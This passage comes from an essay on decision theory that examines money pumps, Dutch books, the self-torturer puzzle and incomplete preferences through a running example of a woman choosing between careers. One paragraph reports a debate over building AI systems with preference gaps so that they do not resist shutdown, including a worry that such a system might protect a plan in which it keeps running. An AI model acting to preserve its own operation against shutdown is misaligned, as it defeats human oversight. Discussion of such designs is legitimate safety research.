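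Cutlery is a favourable example because people use a knife and a fork together. The bet on rain and the bet on no rain have no such connection, and Rabinowicz claims only that it is "by no means obvious" that the values of bets must add up. Schick's point has more force in Ruth's larger choices. A flat beside the concert hall is worth a lot to her if she joins the orchestra and little if she joins the law firm, so she can't sensibly price the flat until she has some idea which job she will take. Even a person with perfectly orderly preferences has reason to decide such things together.

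But deciding on offers together gets difficult when they are spread over time. Ten yes-or-no offers allow 1,024 combinations of answers, and twenty allow more than a million. Rabinowicz also points out that a person's self-control may not reach far enough into the future. Ruth can resolve on Monday to refuse a trade in June, but she can't actually refuse it until June. He therefore calls separate decisions over time "a fact of life", while he regards separate decisions at a single moment as a theoretical construct. Schemes that unfold over time therefore give people a stronger reason to be coherent than one-time Dutch books do, which he finds ironic because the one-time Dutch book is the classic argument.

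People who decide piece by piece can also miss gains. Rabinowicz describes a reverse money pump, in which the recruiter pays Ruth $1 for each swap to a job she likes less. He offers to swap her law contract for the orchestra, then the orchestra for teaching, then teaching for law, and he leaves for good when she refuses. If she accepted all three swaps, she would have her law contract back and $3 more. But she prefers teaching with $2 to law with $3, so she would refuse the last swap. Knowing that, she would refuse the second, because it would leave her with teaching and $2, which she likes less than the orchestra and $1. By the same reasoning, she refuses the first and keeps her law contract with no extra money. If she instead chose from a form listing every outcome, she wouldn't tick law alone, because law with $3 is also listed.

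### A rule that sensible people break

The conditional reading is easiest to accept for Reflection, the rule that ties a person's present beliefs to the beliefs she expects to hold later. Suppose Ruth imagines being at most 50% sure of something on Friday. Reflection requires her, on that supposition, to be at most 50% sure of it now.

Ruth is about to spend the week with an uncle whose gloom is contagious. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by Friday his company will have lowered her confidence that the orchestra will survive the next five years to 50% or less. He knows nothing about orchestras, so even supposing this happens, she is now 75% sure that the orchestra will survive. This violates Reflection, but it is hard to see what else a sensible person would do. Rabinowicz makes the same point using the example of a person who expects to be brainwashed.

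A bookmaker can profit from this all the same. Rabinowicz takes the scheme from the philosopher David Christensen. On Monday the bookmaker sells Ruth two bets:

- for $1, a bet that pays $5 if the uncle gets her down;
- for $15, a bet that pays $20 if the orchestra survives, with her money back if the uncle doesn't get her down.

Both are fair by her Monday beliefs. On Friday, if she is gloomy, the bookmaker offers her $10 for a promise to pay him $20 if the orchestra survives. She is now at most 50% sure that it will, so she accepts.

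| | Bet on the uncle | Monday's bet on the orchestra | Friday's bet on the orchestra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy, orchestra survives | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| Gloomy, orchestra folds | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Not gloomy | −$1 | $0 | not offered | −$1 |

Ruth could refuse Monday's bets if that would keep the bookmaker away on Friday. Skyrms showed how a bookmaker can get round this. The bookmaker makes it clear that he will come on Friday whatever she does on Monday, and he pays her an extra 20 cents for each bet she takes. Each Monday bet is then worth 20 cents to her however she deals with Friday's offer, so she takes both. She ends up 40 cents worse off if she is gloomy and 60 cents worse off if she isn't.

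If a sure loss proved that the loser was irrational, Ruth would be irrational for distrusting beliefs that she knows will be unreliable. A defender can answer that the fault lies with Ruth on Friday, when she is gloomy and has stopped following the evidence, so the scheme never takes money from a person who is otherwise rational. That seems right in this case. But the bookmaker would make the same dollar if the uncle were a well-informed critic and Ruth had unreasonably decided on Monday not to listen to him. The bookmaker's profit comes from the difference between her Monday and Friday beliefs and doesn't show which are at fault.

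### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi, who debated Rabinowicz for years, took nearly the opposite view. He held that arguments about one-time choices could be valid, but not arguments about sequences of choices. When Ruth is offered both weather bets together and takes them, she could have refused both and been better off whatever the weather. When she loses to the recruiter, she has no such option at any one moment. At the first offer, she can only accept or refuse that offer. She can't choose then to refuse all three, because she can only predict what she will do later. So she never chooses something worse than another option she has.

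Levi described her $3 as a tax on her preferences. People may want to arrange their lives to avoid a tax, but reason doesn't require it. He compared someone who gives up a preference to avoid the tax to the fox in the fable, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. He still thought cyclic preferences were irrational, because he believed they left a person with no rational choice when all the options were open to her. Benign cycles undermine that argument, because a person who has one can still choose rationally from the whole set.

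In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) gives a more general argument for a conclusion like Levi's about sequences. He holds that what a person ought to do depends only on her current state of mind, and that her options are the decisions she can make now. A series of actions spread over weeks isn't one of her options, so it can't be rational or irrational. He thinks an attitude can lead her to act to her own disadvantage over time without this being evidence against the attitude. Hedden goes further than Levi first did by also rejecting the one-time Dutch book, because he thinks beliefs that break the laws of probability needn't commit anyone to the losing bets.

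Rabinowicz answers Levi by changing the example. Suppose Ruth could settle all her answers on Monday, and would stick to them if she did, but instead decides on each offer when it comes. Refusing everything is now open to her in the same way as refusing both bets on the table, so Levi's reason for treating the two kinds of scheme differently no longer applies.

Levi accepted the parallel but drew the opposite conclusion. He replied that if Ruth could have considered the whole series and didn't, she is irrational for ignoring options she had, whatever her preferences and whether or not she loses. The exploitation arguments would then give no reason to reject cyclic preferences, because her irrationality would lie entirely in how she decided.

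This standard is too high, Rabinowicz objects, since in practically every choice people leave out more elaborate versions of the options they consider. A person who considers only whole packages would fail it too, because she ignores the option of answering a single offer. He proposes two weaker conditions:

1. The options a person considers must between them cover every possibility.
2. If some available option would turn out better than one she is considering whatever happened, she must consider at least one such option.

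Ruth meets both. "Accept" and "refuse" cover every possible answer to the offer in front of her. Refusing every offer is better than accepting every offer, but she only considers whether to accept this one.

That last step looks too easy, because Ruth passes the test by never asking the question that would show her the loss. If she has the recruiter's three offers in writing, and a minute with a pencil would save her $3, not spending the minute seems careless, and Levi has a point. His standard becomes unreasonable when nobody can say which offers will come, or when working through the combinations would take more effort than the savings are worth, as is the case for most of the decisions Ruth will make about her working life.

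### Plans and the self-torturer

A person can plan a whole sequence of choices and keep to the plan even when a later step looks unattractive on its own, while remaining free to abandon it at every step. Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. Rabinowicz regards it as a more realistic form of unified decision because it doesn't require one early choice that fixes all the later ones.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) uses an invented case to show why someone might need a plan. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device is off at setting 0 and has a thousand settings above that. Once a week he may try out and compare the settings, and then the dial returns to where it was. He may then leave it there or turn it up by one and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between any setting and the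 next, but he can easily feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and the highest is agony.

Each week the man prefers the next setting, because it feels the same as the current one and makes him $10,000 richer. If he acts on that preference every week, he ends up with $10 million and a pain he would pay any amount to be rid of. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle. Looking ahead doesn't help him either, because if he leaves the dial alone this week, he gets the same offer next week, as with the recruiter who repeats his offers.

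Quinn thought that most of us are like the self-torturer. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's examples of eating, smoking and idleness. One more cigarette makes no noticeable difference to a smoker's health, and neither does the one after it.

Quinn's remedy is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point and keep to it. Suppose that during the free trials he finds that setting 100 gives him a dull ache, which he would gladly bear for $1 million. He plans to stop there and does. He still prefers 101 to 100, and his preferences still form a cycle from 0 to 1,000. The plan protects him because he no longer asks each week which of two neighbouring settings he prefers.

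On the usual view, a rational person doesn't pass up something he prefers and can have. Stopping at 100 is then a mistake, because 101 feels the same and pays more, and so is stopping anywhere else short of 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that ordinary reasoning about means and ends solves the puzzle once it applies to *vague projects*, which a person doesn't complete at any definite moment. Living without serious pain seems to be a project of this kind, since no single setting ruins it, though a few hundred together do. If so, the man can have a perfectly good reason to stop somewhere even though he has no reason to stop at exactly 100.

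Gustafsson raises a different difficulty, which is easiest to see in the Upfront Money Pump. The recruiter first asks for a dollar, then offers the orchestra for free, then teaching for free. Ruth plans to refuse all three times and keep law. But once she has refused twice, only the offer of teaching is left. She prefers teaching to law, it is free, and no more offers will follow, so it is hard to see what reason she has to refuse.

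In an online discussion of a similar case, Gustafsson says that she has no such reason. Following the philosopher John Broome, he thinks that what a person could have chosen earlier shouldn't concern her now, which is Decision-Tree Separability again. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted to an online forum, objects that the principle in effect assumes people have no memory and so can't commit to a plan. Replying to a similar proposal, Gustafsson says that his objection has nothing to do with bad memories, because a person may remember her plan perfectly and still have no reason to act on it.

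Rabinowicz explains two ways that defenders of resolute choice can supply the reason. Making the plan may change what the person prefers when the time comes, in which case Ruth does prefer to refuse teaching and the plan has altered a preference after all. Or her commitment may take precedence over her preferences. McClennen seems to have favoured the second answer. He thought a plan binds a person because it is a fair compromise between her earlier and later selves, from which all of them gain, and not merely because her earlier self made it. If Ruth decided each offer separately, she would pay the dollar at the start and end up with law less $1. Under the plan she ends up with law, which is better by the standards of all her selves.

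Gustafsson can accept that the plan is better than paying but object that paying is no longer possible by the time the recruiter offers teaching. Keeping the plan then only gets Ruth law, which she likes less than teaching. His objection has less force against the man with the dial. If the man turns it to 101 because one step makes no difference, he will have the same reason to turn it again at 101 and at 102, and he may well expect that breaking the plan once will end it. Separability allows him to take this into account because it concerns what lies ahead of him. Ruth has no later choices to consider at the last offer. Resoluteness therefore seems easiest to defend in a long series of decisions, such as those about smoking and work, and hardest at the last step of a short pump.

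### Christensen's couple

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), Christensen compares schemes like the one with the gloomy uncle to a bookmaker's dealings with a married couple. Suppose that a wife is 70% sure it will rain tomorrow, her husband is 40% sure, and they share a bank account. The wife pays the bookmaker $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, and the husband sells the bookmaker the same bet for $4.

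| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Her bet, bought for $7 | +$3 | −$7 |
| His bet, sold for $4 | −$6 | +$4 |
| Their account | −$3 | −$3 |

They lose $3 whether or not it rains. Yet each of them bet at a fair price, neither has broken a law of probability, and nobody thinks that spouses must agree about the rain to be rational. Christensen objected to deriving rules about how beliefs should change over time from betting schemes that exploit differences between a person's beliefs at different times. He did not object to the one-time Dutch book against a single person.

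The case of Ruth and her uncle closely parallels the couple's. On Monday Ruth pays $15 for a bet on the orchestra, and on Friday, when she is gloomy, she sells it back for $10. The Monday Ruth and the Friday Ruth together lose $5, just as the couple together lose $3. The extra bet on the uncle only spreads the loss, so that she loses $1 whether or not he depresses her.

Suppose Ruth is divided about the weather at a single time. The part of her that notices clouds is 70% sure of rain, and the part that remembers how often the forecast has been wrong is 40% sure. She bets according to whichever part has her attention, so she buys a bet on rain for $7, sells it for $4, and loses the same $3. Is she like the couple, or is she one person with confused beliefs?

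If she is one believer, her loss is a symptom of inconsistency, as it was on Lewis's reading. She is giving two answers to one question from one body of evidence, which would be a fault even if no bookmaker existed. The remedy is to weigh the clouds against the forecast's record and settle on a single probability.

If Ruth is like the couple, there may be nothing wrong with either part of her. The problem is that both parts draw on one account without consulting each other, and a rule about the account would fix it. The couple might agree that neither will bet without asking the other, or that both will use a price of $5.50 when they bet with joint money. Under either rule the bookmaker makes nothing, and the husband and wife can still disagree about the rain. Ruth could likewise adopt a rule for her bets and leave her parts as they are.

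The $3 loss can't settle which description fits her, because she loses the money on both. What her parts disagree about seems more relevant. On the weather, they are judging the same fact from the same evidence, so at least one has misjudged that evidence unless it permits more than one answer. That makes her more like the confused believer. On her career, her concerns for income and for art aren't competing estimates of anything, so they can rank the jobs differently without either being mistaken. There she is more like the couple. A defender of the arguments might reply that a couple as a unit does bet incoherently, and that a person, unlike a couple, ought to be a unit. But he would have to show that a person ought to be a unit without relying on the loss.

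Ruth's case differs from the couple's in one practical way. Spouses who can't agree can open separate accounts or take jobs in different cities, but Ruth has only one working life for both her love of music and her wish for a good salary. So she needs a settled way of acting more than the couple do. She will lose money if she pays a deposit on a flat near the firm in her law weeks, then forfeits it in her music weeks and pays another near the concert hall. She could stop these losses by deciding to sign nothing until she has wanted the same thing for a month, and she would still want both music and a good salary.

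## The case that unresolved preferences are rational and cannot be exploited

Suppose Ruth waits out the month and still ranks neither job above the other. Even if she has compared them as carefully as she can, Gustafsson would call her irrational, because her preferences violate completeness. Many philosophers and economists reject that requirement. They think a reasonable person who cares about more than one kind of thing will sometimes violate it.

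### A bonus that doesn't settle the choice

The law firm now adds a signing bonus of $1,000. Ruth prefers law with the bonus to law without it, but she is still undecided between law and the orchestra. If she had been indifferent, the bonus would have made her prefer law, so she has a preferential gap. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

Someone could reply that Ruth has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. If she is uncertain by more than $1,000 about how much better one job would be for her, a $1,000 bonus won't make her sure. This reply may well be right about a graduate who has never worked in a law firm, but it is less convincing if Ruth has spent a year in each job and knows what she would be giving up. The example can't rule out a hidden ranking, so the case for gaps also needs an explanation of why there might not be one.

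Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that unresolved preferences can be rational, using the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. He held that neither career need be better than the other, and that they need not be equally good either. On his view, reason rules out bad options but often leaves several good ones, and a person can choose any of these without making a mistake. Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. For example, he thought that a man who has a price in mind for his friends' company hasn't understood friendship.

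Chang agrees that Ruth may be neither mistaken nor indifferent, but thinks the two jobs can be compared. A terrible orchestra job would be clearly worse than the law job, and it could be improved a little at a time until it became the one Ruth was offered. Chang thinks that no single small improvement could make two comparable things incomparable. She concludes that Ruth's two options are comparable and, since neither is better and they aren't equal, that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*.

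Levi saw the gap as an unresolved conflict in the person. Ruth hasn't settled how much income should count against art, so she should consider every weighting she hasn't ruled out, and she may take any job that comes out best on at least one of them. This rule is stricter than one that allows her any job as long as she prefers no other to it. In the earlier table, law scored 10 for income and 1 for art, and the orchestra scored 4 and 9. Suppose a job managing the orchestra's contracts scores 5 and 4. Neither of the others beats it on both counts, but no weighting puts it first, so Levi would rule it out. He thought that further inquiry might resolve such a conflict, and that a person who has to decide sooner shouldn't pretend to have resolved it.

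Economists have doubts about completeness too. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among those who argued that rationality doesn't require it. The usual defence of completeness is that people eventually make choices. Ruth will end up in one job or the other, but she might pick it by tossing a coin, which wouldn't show that she ranked it first or valued the two equally.

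Savage tried to avoid the difficulty by using the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is automatically complete, because at least one of any two jobs is not preferred to the other. But it is not transitive in this case. Law with the bonus is not preferred to the orchestra, and the orchestra is not preferred to plain law, yet law with the bonus is preferred to plain law.

If gaps are rational, some sensitivity to wording may be rational too. When Ruth has a gap, either choice is open to her, so she could lean towards one job when they are described in terms of salary and the other when they are described in terms of music, without making an error. A short commentary, *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), argues that the rule against such effects presupposes completeness, an assumption the paper calls "normatively dubious". This wouldn't excuse someone who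 has a definite preference and reverses it when the wording changes.

### The pump against a gap

Ruth holds the law contract with the bonus, and the recruiter offers to swap it for the orchestra contract. She doesn't prefer what she has, so her preferences allow her to accept, and she does. He then offers to swap the orchestra contract for a law contract without the bonus. Again she doesn't prefer what she has, and she accepts, which leaves her back in law and $1,000 worse off.

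Chang described a scheme of this kind in 1997. It is weaker than the money pumps against cyclic preferences because nothing forces Ruth to trade. She might keep the orchestra contract at the second step, and then the recruiter has only exchanged one job for another. But Gustafsson points out that if she makes both swaps, she has knowingly paid for something she could have kept. He considers this irrational, and argues that if a series of choices is irrational but the person's preferences and beliefs are rational, at least one of the choices must be irrational.

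He thinks the fault has to lie in the first swap, where Ruth gave up something better than what she ended up with. By the second offer, law with the bonus is gone, so the lost bonus is a sunk cost, and she doesn't prefer either remaining job to the other. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does later, so the first swap was irrational even if she goes on to refuse the second. On this view, a person with gaps in her preferences mustn't give up an option for a later choice that could leave her with a worse version of it and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to it.

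Ruth can avoid this scheme by being cautious, but Gustafsson describes another that exploits her caution. Suppose Ruth's gap is wide enough that she would still be undecided between law with $1,000 and the orchestra less $500. She holds law with the full bonus. The recruiter makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What a cautious person does |
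|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give up half the bonus | Law + $500 | Gets offer 2 | Accepts |
| 2. Give up the whole bonus | Plain law | Gets offer 3 | Either |
| 3. Take the orchestra job | Orchestra | Gets offer 4 | Accepts |
| 4. Take the orchestra job and pay $500 | Orchestra − $500 | Keeps law + $1,000 | Either |

Ruth knows all four offers in advance and reasons backward from the last. She could either accept or refuse the fourth. Accepting the third would get her the orchestra. Refusing it might leave her with the orchestra less $500 and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the orchestra, so she would accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between plain law and the orchestra, and she could go either way. Accepting the first would get her law with $500. Refusing it might leave her with plain law and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to law with $500. So she accepts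 the first offer and loses $500 that she could have kept by refusing all four.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and for the two rules about gambles all assume completeness. If a rational person can have gaps in her preferences, these arguments don't show that she must obey those rules.

### Never take less than you have turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, answers the argument. He proposes that a person with gaps in her preferences follow the rule of never picking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down.

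In the two-swap scheme, Ruth turns down law with the bonus when she takes the orchestra contract. The rule then excludes plain law, so she keeps the orchestra. In the four-offer scheme, if she refuses the first offer, she has turned down law with $500, so she won't take plain law at the second offer. If she refuses the orchestra at the third, she won't take the orchestra less $500 at the fourth, and she keeps the full bonus. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the orchestra or to law with $1,000, and she has no reason to pay $500 to avoid those outcomes.

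The rule could make Ruth act against a preference, but only if she faced a choice she hadn't foreseen. Suppose she has turned down law with the bonus and now has to choose between plain law and a third job. The rule excludes plain law, so she has to take the third job. This goes against her preferences only if she likes plain law better. But then she also likes law with the bonus better than the third job, so both remaining jobs are worse than the one she gave up. If she had known this choice was coming, she would not have turned down law with the bonus.

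The proof assumes that Ruth's strict preferences are transitive, that she knows what offers she will get, and that she can work backward from them. If she doesn't know what offers are coming, she may lose money, but her ignorance would be the cause, and someone with a complete ranking could lose money in the same way.

Thornley's rule never requires Ruth to refuse a job that she prefers to the one she holds. This makes it less demanding than the plans that might protect a person with cyclic preferences. With those preferences, she had to refuse a teaching job that she preferred to her own in order to avoid the Upfront Money Pump.

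### What Petersen proves

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops the idea into a set of theorems about two ways of doing badly. A person's preferences might compel her to accept a sure loss, as a cycle does in the Upfront Money Pump. Or they might merely permit her to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, as a gap does in the two-swap scheme. Petersen calls a person *invulnerable* if neither can happen to her.

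The proposed rule is called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each choice, Ruth looks at the plans still open to her and discards any that she likes less than another. She may follow any plan that remains, unless it is worse than an acceptable plan she could have followed earlier. Her preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no chain of "at least as good" comparisons that includes a strict preference leads back to where it started.

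If Ruth knows exactly what choices she will face, she never ends up with something worse than she could have had, even if she reconsiders her plan at every step. The same holds when chance plays a part, as long as the probability of each event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. She doesn't need that condition if she plans by working backward from her last choice. If she instead makes one plan at the start and keeps to it, the result follows directly, because she would never adopt a plan that was worse than another she could have chosen.

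These results show that someone with gaps in her preferences can avoid sure losses by following the rule, but not that she will follow it. They also assume that her preferences stay the same, so the rule suits a season of job offers better than a lifetime. If Ruth turned down law with a bonus at twenty-five, that seems a poor reason to turn down plain law at forty, when she may want different things.

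### Whether the past should matter

Suppose a friend of Ruth's has the same preferences and the same orchestra contract, but the law firm never offered him a bonus. If the recruiter offers both of them plain law, he may accept under the rule but Ruth may not, though they have the same options and the same future. This conflicts with Gustafsson's view that only the options still open should guide a choice.

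Ignoring sunk costs is good advice because people who dwell on them often choose things they like less, such as the rest of a bad meal they have paid for. Thornley's rule never leads people to choose something they like less. When Ruth's preferences leave two options open, deciding based on what she has already refused is at least as good as tossing a coin, and it saves her $1,000.

Gustafsson can grant that she is free to use this method, because his argument requires only that taking plain law at the second offer would not be irrational. He maintains that even a person who is certain she will break the tie in favour of keeping the orchestra would be wrong to make the first swap, because none of his premises depends on what she expects to do. He admits that this may seem puzzling. He suggests that it seems so because we think it would be irrational for her to break such a rule once she has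 it, which conflicts with his principle about options still open.

But Ruth doesn't need that thought. She can agree that taking plain law would be rational, know that she won't do it, and make the first swap without risk. She seems to have no reason to be cautious about a loss she knows she won't suffer. Without the requirement of caution, the four-offer scheme can't force her to pay, and the case against her gap is much weaker than the case against a cycle.

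Others reject the principle altogether. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a personal blog post, does so by appealing to problems in which people supposedly do better by choosing a policy for every situation they might have been in, including those that never arose. That is a much stronger claim, and a person with unresolved preferences can defend herself without it.

### Whether the rule fills the gap

Once Ruth has traded law with the bonus for a place in the orchestra, she will always refuse to switch to plain law. Critics of Thornley's argument ask how this differs from preferring the orchestra to plain law. If it doesn't, she avoids the money pump only by giving up her preferential gap between the two.

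Whether Ruth has acquired a preference depends partly on what a preference is. If preferring something just means choosing it reliably, she has, but if a preference must also show up in other choices, she may not have. Petersen gives an example that separates the two possibilities. If Ruth is offered plain law, law with $1,000, and the orchestra, she takes one of the last two, exactly as she would if she were indifferent between them. If she is then offered law with $1,000, the orchestra, and the orchestra with $1,000, an indifferent person would certainly take the orchestra with $1,000, but Ruth might still take law with $1,000. No complete ranking fits both sets of choices, but a gap in her preferences does.

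Repeated choices might still remove the gap in Ruth's preferences. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if she knows in advance which choices she may face, because she could have picked any of several plans at the start, and following the one she picked doesn't change that. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay.

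When Ruth faces choices she hadn't foreseen, the rule can settle some choices between options she can't rank. Suppose she takes the orchestra over law with the bonus, and the firm then unexpectedly offers her plain law. The rule now requires her to refuse plain law, even though she couldn't rank it against the orchestra. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. If the options fall into groups such that she can rank everything within a group and nothing across groups, then however many choices she faces, she remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. With one group of law contracts and one of orchestra contracts, she would stay free to choose between the best of each.

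But the limit doesn't seem to apply to Ruth. A bonus of $1,000 doesn't settle her choice, but a bonus of $1 million probably would. She can then rank law with $1 million above both plain law and the orchestra, though she can't rank those two against each other, so the options no longer sort into separate groups. She still has a weaker guarantee that the rule restricts her choice among options she can't rank only if one of them is worse than something she could have had.

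The AI researcher John Wentworth objected, in comments on Petersen's article, that this only fills the gap at the start instead of later. He argued that once the agent has somehow picked a plan, it behaves as though it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. Petersen replied that picking a plan isn't ranking it first, since the same agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again. They discussed this at length without settling it, partly because it bears on Thornley's proposal to build AI systems with preference gaps, so that they have no preference about whether people shut them down. Wentworth feared that once such a system had picked a plan in which it keeps running, it would protect that plan.

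The objection matters much less for Ruth. Raz and Chang claimed that reason didn't settle her choice beforehand, not that she would keep wavering afterward. If she spends thirty years in the orchestra and turns down every law firm that calls, her behaviour will look like that of someone who preferred music all along. That doesn't show that she was irrational at the start or secretly ranking the jobs.

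### A committee whose members have vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth had earlier explained gaps differently, as the result of disagreement between parts. The example is a committee that orders pizza and has to agree unanimously to any change. One member likes pepperoni and the other likes mushrooms, so each vetoes a swap away from their preferred topping. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings. The committee has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom, and it keeps whichever of the two it has.

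Ruth would be like this committee if she changed jobs only when the change suited her concerns for income, art and free time alike. She would then refuse the recruiter's first swap, because giving up the bonus and the law salary for the orchestra would lower her income. No other series of swaps would exploit her either. Each swap the committee accepts leaves every member at least as well off, so if even one member cares about money, the committee can never end up with its original contract and less money.

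Conversely, Wentworth argues that any cycle-free set of preferences over finitely many options can be represented as such a committee, in which each member has a complete ranking. The model can also describe people whose choices depend on how they got where they are, such as a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. He therefore hypothesizes that people behave roughly like committees of parts with competing wants.

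He supports the hypothesis with this argument and offers no measurements of how people choose. The unanimity requirement is the most doubtful part. One commenter on the essay thought that decisions in a real mind would be made by majority, and that a person with weak self-control is more like a tug-of-war between groups. Another answered that only parts strong enough to block a particular decision need to count as members. That makes the model more realistic but also harder to refute, since one can always say that a part which lost was too weak to count.

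The vetoes have a cost. Suppose that Ruth has joined the firm. It offers her a month of well-paid weekend work, and later an orchestra invites her to play at a summer festival if she takes unpaid leave. Here are the gains and losses in points for two of her concerns:

| | Income | Art |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend work alone | +10 | −1 |
| Festival alone | −1 | +10 |
| Both | +9 | +9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

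She turns down the weekend work out of concern for art, and the festival out of concern for income. Taking both would have been much better for both art and income than taking neither.

### Contracts between the parts

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdrew the claim that there is nothing wrong with such a committee. They credit Nate Soares, another AI researcher, with persuading Wentworth that the members would gain by making a contract in advance. If each of Ruth's concerns gives up its veto on the offer that lowers its score by one point, each ends up with nine points.

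In their own example, two people, John and David, choose a pizza together. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both, and David ranks it above both. When they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy. When they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both prefer pepperoni. If each lifts his veto, they have in effect a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

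This is the same pattern as in the small-improvement example, where Ruth prefers law with the bonus to plain law but can't rank the orchestra against either. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract would be an improvement wherever this pattern occurs. Suppose that over the years Ruth gets some chances to swap plain law for the orchestra and some to swap the orchestra for law with the bonus. With vetoes, she refuses them all. If one kind of chance comes up more often than the other, lifting both vetoes might leave her in the orchestra much more or much less often than before. So they add a lottery, held once at the start, to decide which vetoes to lift, with the odds set so that her overall chance of ending up in the orchestra stays the same. The only change is that part of her chance of plain law becomes a chance of law with the bonus. They conclude that such contracts will remain worth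 making until no gap of this kind is left.

Petersen thinks this assumes too much about how the committee decides, namely that it considers only the swap in front of it and keeps what it has unless every member approves. A person who looks ahead can avoid the waste without completing her ranking. If Ruth knows that both the weekend work and the festival are coming, she can compare the four plans in the table, see that "both" beats "neither" on each count, and accept the two offers as a package. She doesn't have to decide how much art is worth a given amount of income, and her preference between law and the orchestra as careers remains as unresolved as before.

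The lottery version needs a further assumption about how a person with preference gaps should compare gambles. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the law contract and which contains the orchestra contract, and $1,000 is clipped to the first envelope. However the coin landed, Ruth would be choosing between law and the orchestra, one of them with $1,000 added, and she has no preference between those options. The principle of Statewise Maximality therefore allows her to have no preference between the envelopes either, but Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the first, because it gives her the same chance of each job plus $1,000.

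Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the second principle and answer two arguments for the first in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. If they are right, Ruth also ought to prefer Wentworth and Lorell's lottery, since it doesn't change her chance of the orchestra and improves the rest. But she can prefer one gamble to another and still have no preference between the jobs.

Other lotteries are harder to justify. Suppose that Ruth can accept only one of the weekend work and the festival, and considers tossing a coin to choose between them. She can expect to gain 4.5 points on each of her two concerns (half of 10 minus half of 1), so the toss is better than staying as she is on both. Yet she doesn't prefer either of its possible results to staying as she is. A principle called Negative Dominance says that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible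 outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second, so it rules out preferring the toss. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, for people with enough gaps in their preferences, this principle conflicts with Independence, one of the two rules about gambles behind Expected Utility Theory. The paper concludes that Independence should be rejected. So a person with gaps could reasonably refuse to settle them by lottery, even when the lottery is better on each of her concerns.

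### What the contracts require of a person

Two business partners who made Ruth's bargain would need to know that both offers were coming. If Ruth lifts the veto on the weekend work and the festival never invites her, she has 10 more points for income and one less for art, which her concern for art alone would have ruled out. Wentworth and Lorell point out that partners who expect different offers may not find terms that suit them both, and that a contract may have to change as they learn more. Ruth has some advantage over two partners because her concerns for income and art can draw on the same knowledge.

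Ruth is less able than the partners to keep the bargain. By the time of the festival, she has already been paid for the weekends, and the festival would only cost her money. If her concern for income can still block it, the bargain fails, and if she foresees this, she has no reason to accept the weekend work on those terms. Unlike the partners, she can't sign a contract and enforce it in court, but she can accept the festival invitation before she starts the weekend work, or promise the other players that she will come. If the same two offers come every year, she also has a reason to keep the bargain, since breaking it would spoil an arrangement she wants to use again.

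Wentworth and Lorell notice a related oddity in their model. The members look only one swap ahead when they trade, but they plan far ahead when they make contracts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could make sense if something else, such as a designer or natural selection, did the planning. For a person, the planning might come from upbringing, or from a habit like keeping Sundays free for the cello.

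The bargain also works only if each concern gains more than it loses. This doesn't require a common scale for income and art, because each concern's gain of 10 is compared only with its own loss of 1. But if the festival reduced income by 12 points, no bargain would be possible. If several bargains are possible, say two festivals for each month of weekends or one for every two months, the parts have to agree on one, and Wentworth and Lorell allow that such bargaining can break down. And if Ruth values something the way Raz thought people value their friends, she may refuse to give it up for any amount of anything else.

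Her small, repeated choices about weekends and summers come closest to meeting these conditions. Her choice between law and the orchestra is furthest from meeting them, because she chooses once and no later offer will make up for what she gives up. The only contract that could settle that choice in advance is a coin toss between the two careers.

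## The case that coherence is the wrong standard for limited minds

To stay out of trouble, Ruth has had to know which offers were coming, reason backward from the last one, and remember every job she had turned down. Most people do these things badly, and some psychologists think they are right not to try very hard. On this view, a mind with limited time and memory should aim for choices that turn out well, which won't always be consistent with one another.

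Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, contrast coherence with *correspondence*, or how well someone's beliefs and choices match the world, as measured by accuracy, health or wealth, for example. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does has coherent beliefs. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and delayed a treatment programme. By one estimate, the delay led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it doesn't is incoherent, because her probabilities add up to 100.9%, but her beliefs are far closer to the truth.

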